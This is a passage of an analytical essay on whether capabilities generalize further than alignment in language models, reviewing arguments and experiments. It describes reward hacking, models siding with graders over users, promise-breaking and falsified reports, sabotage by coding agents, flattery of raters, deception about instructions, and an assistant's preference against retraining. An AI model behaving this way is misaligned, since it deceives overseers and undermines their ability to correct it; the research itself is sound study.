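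Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whoever passed on the most genes, and it gave people hunger and sexual desire. When people learned how reproduction works, they did not adopt the spread of their genes as a goal, and they invented contraception. One case can show that a learner's goals may differ from what it was selected for, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely this is in language models, which learn by a different method and whose developers can watch and retrain them.

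Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, leans towards pessimism but thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons. He prefers a story about a designer who gives humans their drives, tests them in prehistoric Africa, and returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream, video games and birth control. She had tested the drives only in the world as it was before humans transformed it. The story fits a language model to the extent that the model works for long periods without supervision and creates its own new conditions.

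### The argument in premises

In August 2026, Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*. He accepts that a model that acts smart on its training data usually keeps acting smart elsewhere, but denies that the same is true of acting in line with human values. His case doesn't depend on a sharp left turn. His three arguments are the first three premises below. The fourth comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

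1. Almost any training signal rewards general competence, while only a precisely designed one rewards good values.
2. A capable system notices and repairs its factual errors, because they get in the way of whatever it is trying to do.
3. A flawed value has no outside standard that would correct it, because the system judges its values by the values it already has.
4. Reality checks predictions everywhere, while human approval is a proxy for good values that a system can satisfy in the wrong way.

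If these hold, competence should extend to new conditions more reliably than good dispositions do.

The premises concern where corrective signals come from, which depends on the training and the environment, so they apply to a single shared network as well as to a system with separate modules. Suppose one network stores a factual error and a flaw in its dispositions in the same weights, and any training example that touches on either has a 1 percent chance of exposing and removing it. The chance that each survives then depends on how many examples touch on it, regardless of where the network stores it. If 1,000 examples touch on the fact, the error survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If only 10 touch on the disposition, the flaw survives with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

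In this example, developers could fix the problem by collecting more data about the disposition. But if the people rating the answers liked the flaw, more data would strengthen it. Premise 1 is mostly about too little signal and premise 4 about a misleading signal, so they call for different remedies.

The calculation also assumes that correcting the fact leaves the disposition unchanged, which may not hold when both depend on the same network. A disposition that relies on well-tested knowledge, for example, might improve when training corrects that knowledge. So although the premises apply to language models, the conclusion does not necessarily follow from them.

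### Whether any training signal will do

Bushnaq gives the example of a developer who means to train a model on weather records but uses Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will recite weather records less well than planned, but it will still know more than before. Even a model that learns to deceive its supervisor may have to become cleverer to do so. Good values are much easier to miss. He imagines a model with something like human empathy that spends part of its mathematics training wondering whether the work does any good. It scores slightly worse than a model with stranger goals that thinks only about the mathematics, so training favours the stranger goals.

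The part about competence is broadly right, but "almost any signal" is too strong. The dynamics models in *AnyGoal* learned a shortcut from recordings of experts even though their only task was to predict what happened next. Byrnes mentions reports that early reasoning models, after training on problems with checkable answers, got better at new science problems but slightly worse at poetry. A training signal rewards the competence its tasks require, and a shortcut is enough where the tasks allow one.

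The premise also implies a different division from the gap. If generalization depends on how many tasks reward something, that does not neatly separate knowledge from dispositions. Persistence, a disposition, helps with nearly every long task, while knowing where a particular cellist was born helps with almost none. If Bushnaq is right about the mechanism, persistence should generalize well, and knowledge of obscure facts should be fragile.

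Seeking reward may be another disposition that helps almost everywhere. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about how to get reward with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) uses a more general framework and similarly predicts that more varied training with the same computing budget favours strategies that work across environments.

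The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and that another authority, such as its users, liked something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and did not find the effect.

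If training does produce reward-seeking, the result would be bad for safety but would not quite be an example of the gap. The model would have learned the wrong objective, but that objective would hold up across many environments.

### How approval selects the wrong disposition

Yudkowsky points out that questions about the world have a narrow range of right answers. When a system has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training adjusts the network. He argues that training does not similarly correct a goal that matches the developers' wishes on the training examples but differs from them elsewhere. Many different goals fit the same examples, and each can be coherent.

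Human feedback also contains systematic errors. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns their mistake. In the extreme case, a system could get high ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of the rating process.

Developers also train on preferences, so training can correct behaviour as forcefully as it corrects predictions. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because his point is about which behaviour the corrections favour. A model that flatters its raters receives a strong and consistent signal to keep flattering them.

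A wrong disposition can also spread when the reward contains no mistake. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included a suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They then asked the model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and measured how much its answers changed with the suggestion.

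Each condition had three runs. When the training suggestions were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50 percent, one run did. At 10 and 25 percent, and with no suggestions, the effect stayed near zero.

Soubki and colleagues explain the change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, it says

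change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an answer's score for the trait (for example, 1 if it follows the suggestion and 0 if it does not), and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The trait becomes more common if answers that show it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the suggestion, and these are right 75 percent of the time, while the rest are right 25 percent of the time. A training step multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. The share that follows the suggestion rises to 0.5 × (0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.55. If suggestions were right only 25 percent of the time, answers that followed them would be no more accurate than the rest, and the share would stay at half.

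In the experiment, the equation's estimates came within 0.016 of the measured changes, averaged over the runs in each condition. But the equation accounts for changes from one training step to the next, not how a run will end, so it cannot predict which of three similar runs will learn to follow suggestions.

The experiment supports the claim that training can select a disposition nobody wanted. It is weaker support for the gap, because a model that follows wrong suggestions also gets the arithmetic wrong. In some runs, rewarding correct answers led the model to a shortcut that replaced competent behaviour, which is some evidence against the premise that almost any signal rewards competence. The experiment also used a very small model and only three runs per condition.

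Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports a similar pattern in widely used models. They often aim to appear successful, and they seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. The post bases this on impressions from using the models, and says the two problems probably have partly separate causes. Low effort is also hard to tell apart from low skill on such tasks, because training that cannot recognise good work cannot teach effort or skill.

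For language models, the contrast between reality and approval is less sharp than Yudkowsky makes it. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, most of it written by people. When a writer repeats a popular misconception, the model scores best by predicting the misconception, so text is a proxy for the truth much as ratings are a proxy for good values. Text has the advantage that writers make many different mistakes, while true accounts of the same event tend to agree, so a model that has inferred what happened can predict many documents at once. This is a reason to expect accurate knowledge where many independent sources overlap, and a weaker reason where few people wrote about a subject or most of them made the same mistake.

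### Self-correction with the weights unchanged

Bushnaq illustrates self-correction with a model that has learned to calculate logarithms but, because of a quirk in its training data, is also biased towards answers whose first digit is 2. While modelling a suspension bridge after training, it gets a logarithm wrong, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. The model looks for the mistake, finds the bad logarithm and recalculates it without relying on that bias.

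This works within one deployment, without changing the weights. A model can also catch errors without an outside test, by noticing that two of its conclusions conflict. But a correction lasts only while it is in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Byrnes pointed out in early 2025 that the public models of the time could accumulate corrections only within that window or through further training. An agent that keeps notes can carry a correction into later sessions, but its weights still lead it to expect a 2 until further training changes them.

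The premise is therefore true of single deployments but mostly false of lasting change. It also covers only errors that cause visible trouble. A model has little chance of catching a wrong date in a biography without looking it up, because the error doesn't make code fail or contradict anything else in the conversation.

Self-correction also makes comparisons harder. A test is uneven if a model can check its calculations but its conduct is judged by its first response. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization is uneven in the same way.

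As an example involving values, Bushnaq imagines a model that has learned to be nice but also to make people dependent on it, because their dependence sometimes earned it higher ratings. If the model notices the second desire, it might try to get rid of it, but it might equally decide to drop the niceness or blend the two into something new, depending on what it already wants. He draws a comparison with people who feel a rush of adrenaline before a mathematics test. They try to calm down because panic gets in the way of something they want, whereas few people feel a need to bring their sexual desires back into line with reproduction.

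A language model has some outside standards for its values. Its training data includes a great deal about what people value and perhaps a document describing how its developers want it to behave, and it can compare its conduct with both. But it may have no reason to act on the comparison. Bushnaq considers a model that wants to value whatever its trainers want it to value, and replies that developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate. That reply is fair for a badly flawed model but weaker for a model with many good dispositions and one bad one, because the good ones might well be strong enough to correct the bad one. How often language models are in that position is an empirical question.

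Only two of the four premises are about generalization. The claim that a capable system repairs its errors is about how it copes with new conditions, and the claim about flawed values is about why an existing flaw would survive in those conditions. The other two, on competence and approval, are about which dispositions training selects.

A model that learned to flatter its raters will flatter them on the training questions too, and the flattery generalizes well to new users. Bushnaq acknowledges this when he writes that trainers may fail to recognise good behaviour even on the training data. Someone who first noticed the flattery after release could mistake it for a failure to generalize.

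### What the view predicts

The clearest prediction is that on unfamiliar inputs, with the weights unchanged, skills and knowledge will hold up better than dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. Beren Millidge has argued the opposite. The premises also imply less obvious predictions, which help test the explanation as well as the conclusion.

| Situation | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
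|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs, weights unchanged | Skills and knowledge hold up better than good dispositions | Both decline about equally, or dispositions hold up better |
| More capable models with similar safety training | The difference persists or grows | The difference shrinks as models improve |
| Long tasks with checkable results | Models repair factual errors more often than lapses in conduct | Models repair both about equally often |
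| Fine-tuning on ordinary data | Refusals weaken and widely useful skills survive, but rarely used facts weaken too | Refusals weaken while rarely used facts survive |
| The same safety data, moved earlier in training | Little change, as the feedback is no broader or more accurate | Earlier training alone removes the difference |

The prediction about fine-tuning concerns what a model retains, so it needs an extra step in the argument. Training on ordinary data reinforces general competence but not a model's refusals or obscure facts absent from the data. If refusals fade while those facts survive, the source of the corrective signals cannot fully explain the difference.

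Soares would give these results less weight than Bushnaq should. He says in advance that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, and he expects systems to improve on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn without becoming any safer after it. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing certain capability levels, which he does not specify, without a sharp left turn. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. His version is therefore very hard to test before the turn happens. Bushnaq's premises describe how training already works, so they should hold for the models researchers can test today.

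## The view that it does not carry over

Soares and Bushnaq both treat good values as something training must get exactly right, with nothing to repair them if it doesn't. Their critics disagree for different reasons. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks language models learn human values easily because text is full of them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a trained disposition could generalize as far as the knowledge it draws on. One can also accept that good behaviour is fragile but blame how developers train it.

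### Values as part of world knowledge

In 2024, after reading an offhand remark that reward models usually generalize better than the policies trained with them, Millidge argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. He reasoned that people write about what they value all the time, so a model learns human values almost as a by-product of learning to predict text. He thought pursuing a goal over a long period in a complicated world was much harder, and pointed to the difficulties AI agents had at the time.

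He supports this partly by pointing to how little developers often add to a language model to build a reward model: a small network, or even a single linear layer. If such a small addition is enough to tell good answers from bad ones, the language model must already represent most of the information needed to do so.

He also argues that judging is generally easier than producing. It is easier to check a proof than to find one, and easier to say whether a situation would be good than to bring it about. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also treat it as bad and will usually do fine, but pessimism can't make up for a missing skill.

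His other evidence comes from people. He thinks human problems mostly come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Young children know when things aren't going the way they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they can do much about it.

The argument becomes stronger if a system's goal refers to its own world knowledge. Suppose the gridworld agent's reward model gives points for whatever the rest of the agent recognises as an apple. When the agent learns to recognise green apples, its goal extends to them with no further training on rewards. But better knowledge improves the goal only if the goal already refers to the right thing. If the reward model instead gives points for whatever the agent recognises as red, better colour vision makes the agent better at finding red tiles.

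### Judging and acting

The best reply to Millidge is that a system can know what people value without acting on it. The gridworld agent, for example, correctly predicts that stepping on the red tile will displease its designers, but steps on it anyway. A system knows a value if it can tell which outcomes satisfy that value, and acts on the value if that judgement changes what it does.

Most of Millidge's examples concern judging:

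| Example | Judging or acting |
|---|---|
| Small reward models | Judging. The reward model scores answers that another network writes |
| Checking a proof | Judging, and about truth rather than value |
| Treating uncertain outcomes as bad | Acting, but only if the system's judgements already control its choices |
| People rarely mistake bad situations for good ones | Judging. People often do things that they think are bad |
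| Young children know what they want | Acting, but on the child's own wants, not the parents' |

The example of proofs also doesn't separate values from capabilities, because the ability to judge something, such as a bridge design, is itself a capability. The example of proofs shows only that some tasks are easier than others, and judging values may well be one of the easy ones.

The example of children comes closest to supporting Millidge's argument, because a child's wants do affect how the child behaves. But it supports only the claim that wants extend to new situations, not that they are the wants somebody else hoped to instil. The CoinRun agents' tendency to run to the right also extended to new levels.

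Developers can connect judging to acting by letting a reward model choose among a language model's answers, so that good judgement can make up for a poor policy. Suppose that, on an unfamiliar request, the language model writes an acceptable answer 30 percent of the time. If it writes eight answers and a perfect judge picks one, the result is acceptable with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent.

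However, suppose that 1 percent of answers exploit a flaw in the judge, which scores them above all others. The judge would pick one of these about 8 percent of the time when choosing from eight answers, and more than 99 percent of the time when choosing from 500. Millidge acknowledges this kind of problem, warning that a policy optimized directly against a reward model may find the reward model's weaknesses, especially if the policy is the more powerful network. He also writes that giving a model-based agent a value to plan for is trivial, but that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that also acts from learned habits. A language model is more like the second kind of agent, so his argument leaves open how to instil values in it, which is the step that matters most here.

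That step may be shorter for a language model than for other systems, because a language model acts by producing text, which it learned to do by predicting what people write. In the forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter points out that a model trained on English text can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, just as it can predict a chemical reaction. Such a prediction isn't a desire to do the right thing, but it determines what happens if the predicted response is a command that a computer then executes. On this account, a model acts well if it predicts the behaviour of someone who acts well, so the problem becomes whose behaviour it predicts.

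### Post-training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues, who credit the basic idea to earlier writers, start by observing that predicting text requires modelling the people in it. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a model has to work out what each of them believes and wants. By the end of pretraining, it can therefore write as many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

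They describe each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If x is a prompt, y the answer that training reinforces, and c a possible character, one can write this as

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Training on an answer makes a character more probable to the extent that the character would have given that answer. In a new situation, the model then applies everything it has learned about how such a character behaves. A few thousand examples of honest answers about medicine and history might make the Assistant honest about a subject the examples never mentioned, because the model has learned that people who are honest about some subjects tend to be honest about others.

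In a model-based agent, improving the dynamics model does not change the reward model. If Marks and colleagues are right, knowledge and dispositions are connected in a language model, and a disposition can extend to any situation in which the model can predict what the character would do. This is a reason to doubt that the gap carries over to language models, even if it were firmly established in agents.

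Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect post-training to work this way. First, it may teach a model little that is fundamentally new and mostly draw out abilities the model already has, although they note conflicting evidence. Second, nearly all post-training examples are conversations in which one party behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Adapting an existing model of such a person is a simpler way to fit those examples than building a new system of goals from scratch. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

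### Whether training selects the intended character

Several characters can fit the same training examples, just as "apples" and "red tiles" fitted the same rewards. Suppose that before post-training, a model assigns probability 0.2 to a conscientious assistant, 0.3 to a flatterer who tells raters what they want to hear, and 0.5 to a careless assistant. The conscientious assistant and the flatterer would each give the reinforced answer with probability 0.9, and the careless assistant with probability 0.3. After ten examples, the careless assistant has almost no probability left, the conscientious one has about 40 percent, and the flatterer has about 60 percent. A thousand more examples of the same kind would not change the ratio of the conscientious assistant to the flatterer.

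Examples in which the Assistant contradicts a rater who is wrong would distinguish the conscientious character from the flatterer. If the conscientious character would do this with probability 0.8 and the flatterer with 0.2, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the conscientious character by four, and three examples raise its probability to about 98 percent. But if raters dislike being contradicted and mark such answers down, training shifts the odds toward the flatterer. The mistaken ratings that worry Yudkowsky and Bushnaq therefore matter here too, and the persona mechanism would spread their effects across everything the flatterer does.

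Marks and colleagues are aware of this. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs in its pretraining text are characters like HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When researchers started a response from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning about hiding its goal, the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Its post-training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips.

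Developers can also select a bad trait by rewarding an answer that looks harmless. For example, if they want a model to keep its instructions confidential and train it to say that it has none, they reinforce what a liar would say. They could get the same confidentiality from an honest character by training the model to say that it can't reveal its instructions.

Even the intended character may generalize in ways its developers dislike. Marks and colleagues expect that an Assistant that prefers not to answer harmful requests would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. This preference follows naturally from the character, but it would be unwelcome to a developer who needs to correct a mistake in training.

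A more basic objection is that some of a model's behaviour may not come from any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know what happened. The system still deceives its users, and examining each character for dishonesty would not reveal it.

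Heavier post-training might make this more common. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer paper, raises the worry that models with longer and more intensive post-training will be less like personas. Marks and colleagues say they did not get the impression that the theory became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A commenter in the forum discussion quotes another possibility from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a model trained on long tasks keeps its honest assistant persona, but what it counts as honest gradually changes until a convenient falsehood no longer seems like a lie.

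The theory is also easy to apply after the fact. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express malice in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that malicious people are more likely to write such code. Another commenter replied that careless programmers write most insecure code, so the theory could have explained the absence of malice equally well. One of the paper's authors answered that the examples contained flaws inserted for no apparent reason, and that the theory only requires malice to become more common than it was before training. That defence is reasonable in this case, but the commenter is right that predictions made in advance would be much better evidence.

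### Late training on little data

Someone unconvinced by these two arguments might still doubt that fragile behaviour is evidence of anything special about objectives. Developers usually teach dispositions near the end of training, with much less data than they use for world knowledge, as *K2-Horizon* illustrates. A fact taught at the same point from the same number of examples might be equally easy to lose.

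This would explain the fragility without any difference between beliefs and goals. A model may have read that Paris is the capital of France in encyclopedias, novels, timetables and arguments about football, but practised refusing only when somebody plainly asks for something harmful in a chat. The comparison is then between broad training, which happens to cover knowledge, and narrow training, which happens to cover dispositions.

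The amount of data, its variety and its position in training could each matter separately. Suppose each new kind of situation eliminates half of the wrong rules that still fit the data. Ten kinds would leave about one wrong rule in a thousand, while a thousand examples of one kind would leave half of them. Lack of variety is therefore the more likely explanation for failures on new inputs, and a small but varied dataset could do better than a large repetitive one.

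The effect of lateness needs a different explanation. Neural networks tend to lose old lessons when they learn new ones, so early training can be more durable only if later training keeps using what the model learned early. Much of what a model learns after basic grammar depends on grammar and exercises it again. Little or no training follows the last round of safety training, so little or nothing else the model learns depends on it.

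If this argument is right, the obvious remedy is to train models on more types of decisions and in more contexts, as *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes. These decisions would include whether to evade human control and what to do with an opportunity to run the world. The paper also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A model that recognised that an opportunity was staged might learn only how to behave in staged situations.

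The best reply is that more feedback doesn't help if the feedback is wrong. Bushnaq denies that the main problem is models overfitting their training data and misunderstanding what their supervisors want. If the supervisors misjudge what good behaviour is, broader training teaches the same mistake in more situations. Moving the data earlier might not help either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that adding fictional documents about well-behaved AIs before post-training did not reliably improve behaviour in chat and agent tests. OpenAI allows that more data or an earlier start might work.

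Bushnaq's premise about training signals implies that good feedback is harder to come by than information about the world, which may explain the scarcity of data. If so, his explanation and the late-and-little-data argument share part of the cause. They still differ on whether a fact taught on equally poor data would be just as fragile, and on how much improved training could achieve.

### Where Byrnes thinks each side is right

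Byrnes's evolutionary story about a designer and her humans supports the pessimists, but in the same review he agrees with Millidge's side that people can have preferences about things nobody knows how to do. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he firmly opposes making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover actions well beyond its current abilities. When the AI is unsure, it can ask or act conservatively.

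In his account, the two sides mostly answer different questions. The optimists say that an AI robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient would act on that motive in a wide variety of situations. The pessimists ask whether the motive is robust, especially once the AI starts changing its own situation.

Byrnes worries about a loop in which a system generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without limit. Humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way, with much the same brains as 100,000 years ago. Each round brings new options and concepts, and a motive that worked before may not work once they appear. The models Byrnes was considering barely did this, so he thought their good behaviour could not settle the dispute.

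One of several grounds for optimism he considers is that people will stay involved in nearly every step and can clarify their preferences as new options appear. He thinks people used language models this way when he wrote, and he is happy with that use, but he doesn't expect it to last once AIs can make open-ended progress alone.

Another is that an AI's good motives will survive the loop because it applies its creativity only to the problem it was given. Byrnes thinks this could go either way, depending on how the AI works. He adds that even obedience might not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of leaks, and an AI that follows their preferences would help them do it. An AI that questioned those preferences would need some other source of good judgement, which Millidge's argument doesn't provide.

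Developers might also do better than the designer in Byrnes's story, who gave humans only crude drives. One reader replied that language models get a far more detailed account of what people want, from court rulings, philosophy and millions of personal stories. Byrnes accepts that developers could try to make a learned concept, such as human flourishing, into an AI's explicit goal. But he doubts that anyone can predict what would happen to that goal as the AI's concepts repeatedly changed, and he remains mildly pessimistic.

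His distinction between a robust motive and one that merely looks robust is the most useful part of the review. It turns much of the dispute into a question about training, which experiments can address for existing models. These experiments can show whether dispositions already fail under milder changes, and why, but not what would happen after many rounds of the loop.

### Four questions that separate the views

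The views give different answers to four questions. Some cells are empty because Millidge's argument is about generalization and says little about further training.

| Question | The gap carries over | Millidge | Persona selection | Late training on little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On new inputs, do dispositions fail where knowledge holds? | Yes | No, values generalize at least as far | Not where the model knows how the selected character would act | Yes, but facts taught equally narrowly fail too |
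| What does fine-tuning remove? | Good dispositions and rarely used facts, but not widely useful skills | – | Mostly the choice of character, so knowledge of the old one survives | Whatever the model learned late and from few examples |
| Does timing matter, or only content? | Mainly content, because earlier feedback is no more accurate | – | Timing can matter if early text supplies better characters | Timing and amount matter more than content |
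| Does training one disposition change others? | Traits that earn reward spread, but good ones need their own feedback | – | Yes, traits that go together in people change together | Little, unless the training data cover them |

The question about new inputs tests the gap most directly, but the answer depends on what counts as a disposition failing. A model that explains why a request is harmful and then complies has generalized its knowledge of values but not its conduct. Millidge could count the explanation as evidence for his view, while Bushnaq would count the compliance as evidence for his. A fair test therefore has to score explanation and conduct separately.

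## Whether safety training fails on new inputs where capabilities hold

The closest counterpart to the experiments on agents is to keep a language model's weights fixed and change only its inputs. If the gap carries over, the model should still do its tasks well on the new inputs but stop following its safety training. Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this happens because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so a model can understand some requests that its safety training didn't cover. They called this mismatched generalization.

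Testing this requires measuring a model's capabilities and its safety on the same new inputs. Suppose a model learned to refuse harmful requests in English, and researchers then test it in Welsh. Its accuracy on harmless questions falls from 90 to 60 percent, and its rate of refusing harmful requests falls from 95 to 80 percent. Accuracy has fallen by twice as many percentage points as refusal, but both error rates have quadrupled, from 10 to 40 percent and from 5 to 20 percent, so it is unclear whether one generalized better than the other. A grader may also mistake low capability for safety, because a model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a useless answer that the grader counts as harmless.

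### A synthetic model of refusal

Researchers can control a model's competence more easily in an artificial language. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduces one in which every input combines an operation with text to perform it on. Each operation replaces every symbol in the text with another by a fixed rule. Whether an input counts as unsafe depends on the combination, as in English, where "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not.

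They trained a small network to predict text in this language, then to follow instructions, and finally to respond to unsafe inputs with an empty token. To create mismatched generalization, they left some operations out of the last stage. Each omitted operation had a counterpart that followed the same replacement rule and was included in that stage. The network had therefore learned to carry out both operations in each pair but had been trained to refuse with only one of them.

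Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. The changes moved the internal signals of unsafe inputs towards the null space of a layer's weights (the directions that the layer maps to zero). This grouped unsafe inputs into a cluster separate from safe ones. Inputs that got past the safety training had internal signals close to those of safe inputs, so the network processed them as if they were safe. Experiments on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters supported this account.

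In this setting, refusal is a small addition that works when an input resembles the cases used to train it. That fits the gap, but it fits the explanation from late training on little data equally well. To separate the two, researchers could use the same design to teach the network a harmless new behaviour in the last stage, with the same operations, and check whether it carries over to the twins. If it doesn't, the problem is narrow training, regardless of what is being taught.

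### Early examples in language models

Shah and colleagues included a language model, DeepMind's Gopher, among their 2022 examples of goal misgeneralization. They gave it sample dialogues in which it evaluated expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking for the unknown values. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none, it always asked at least one pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

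Gopher's weights were fixed and it could still do the arithmetic, so this is an example of competence with a slightly wrong goal. But Gopher learned that goal from a few examples in its prompt, all of which included asking a question, so the result is weak evidence about dispositions that developers train into the weights.

Their other example, InstructGPT, concerns such a disposition. OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it also gave informative answers to harmful requests. This may not be misgeneralization, because OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, and the model may have learned what they rewarded.

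### From chat to agent tasks

Developers now use the same models for conversation and for long tasks in which the model writes files and runs commands. The shift from conversation to these tasks is a natural one to study, because nobody has to design an input to defeat the safety training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) observed a model behaving differently in the two kinds of use.

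In one study, researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It also began to cooperate with malicious people and to attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, including in the study's own code.

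The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. Mismatched generalization predicts this result, since the model remained a capable agent but its good conduct did not carry over to those tasks. More varied safety training was one of the measures that worked, which again suggests that narrow training was a cause.

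However, one disposition in the same experiment generalized very well. Training on coding tasks led the model to attempt some sabotage, even though nobody rewarded it for sabotage. The safety training had to overcome this bad disposition, which already extended across many situations, and succeeded only in situations like its own examples. So the experiment is poor evidence that dispositions in general generalize poorly.

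There is also some evidence that good dispositions can carry over to new subjects. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result by rewarding an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The model improved in domains left out of training and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to make the model behave badly by assigning it a hostile persona. Two newer models benefited much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to those models having less room to improve.

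### Pleasing the grader

In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level coincided throughout training. For a language model, doing what the developers intend usually coincides with doing what the grader (the process that scores the model's outputs) rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

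Moving the coin was enough to separate the two goals in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues instead had to change what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style f and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking compares how often the copies use style f:

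gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, so a positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents must describe both parties' preferences because, in early trials that described only one, models often inferred that others shared it. A change in style could then have come from a tendency to please anyone, rather than that party in particular.

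The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The o3 results mentioned earlier come from applying the method to four versions of the model from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

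Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. When the documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The change in documents thus multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

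This looks like competent pursuit of a proxy. The late version could do the task under either set of beliefs, but its beliefs affected whether it kept its word. Unlike the CoinRun agents, which kept running right whatever happened to the coin, the o3 version changed its conduct when it acquired new beliefs about the grader, so its proxy drew on its world knowledge. It resembles a gridworld agent that gives points for whatever it recognises as red, which can pursue the wrong goal in more places as its knowledge improves. If reward-seeking is common, the wrong objective may generalize about as far as the model's understanding of how people train and test it.

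It is less clear what such a model would do if it believed there was no grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that its behaviour would then no longer be tied to what developers want, but they did not train any model to hold that belief. The method also changes the weights, so it is not strictly a test of generalization, and it assumes the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Because this o3 run had no safety training, the results show what reinforcement learning for capabilities can produce, not how well safety training holds up afterwards.

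The evidence for a trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The negative result that vigji got with Olmo 3 could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

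They had more success with two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models often learn to exploit loopholes in their training environments without being told to.

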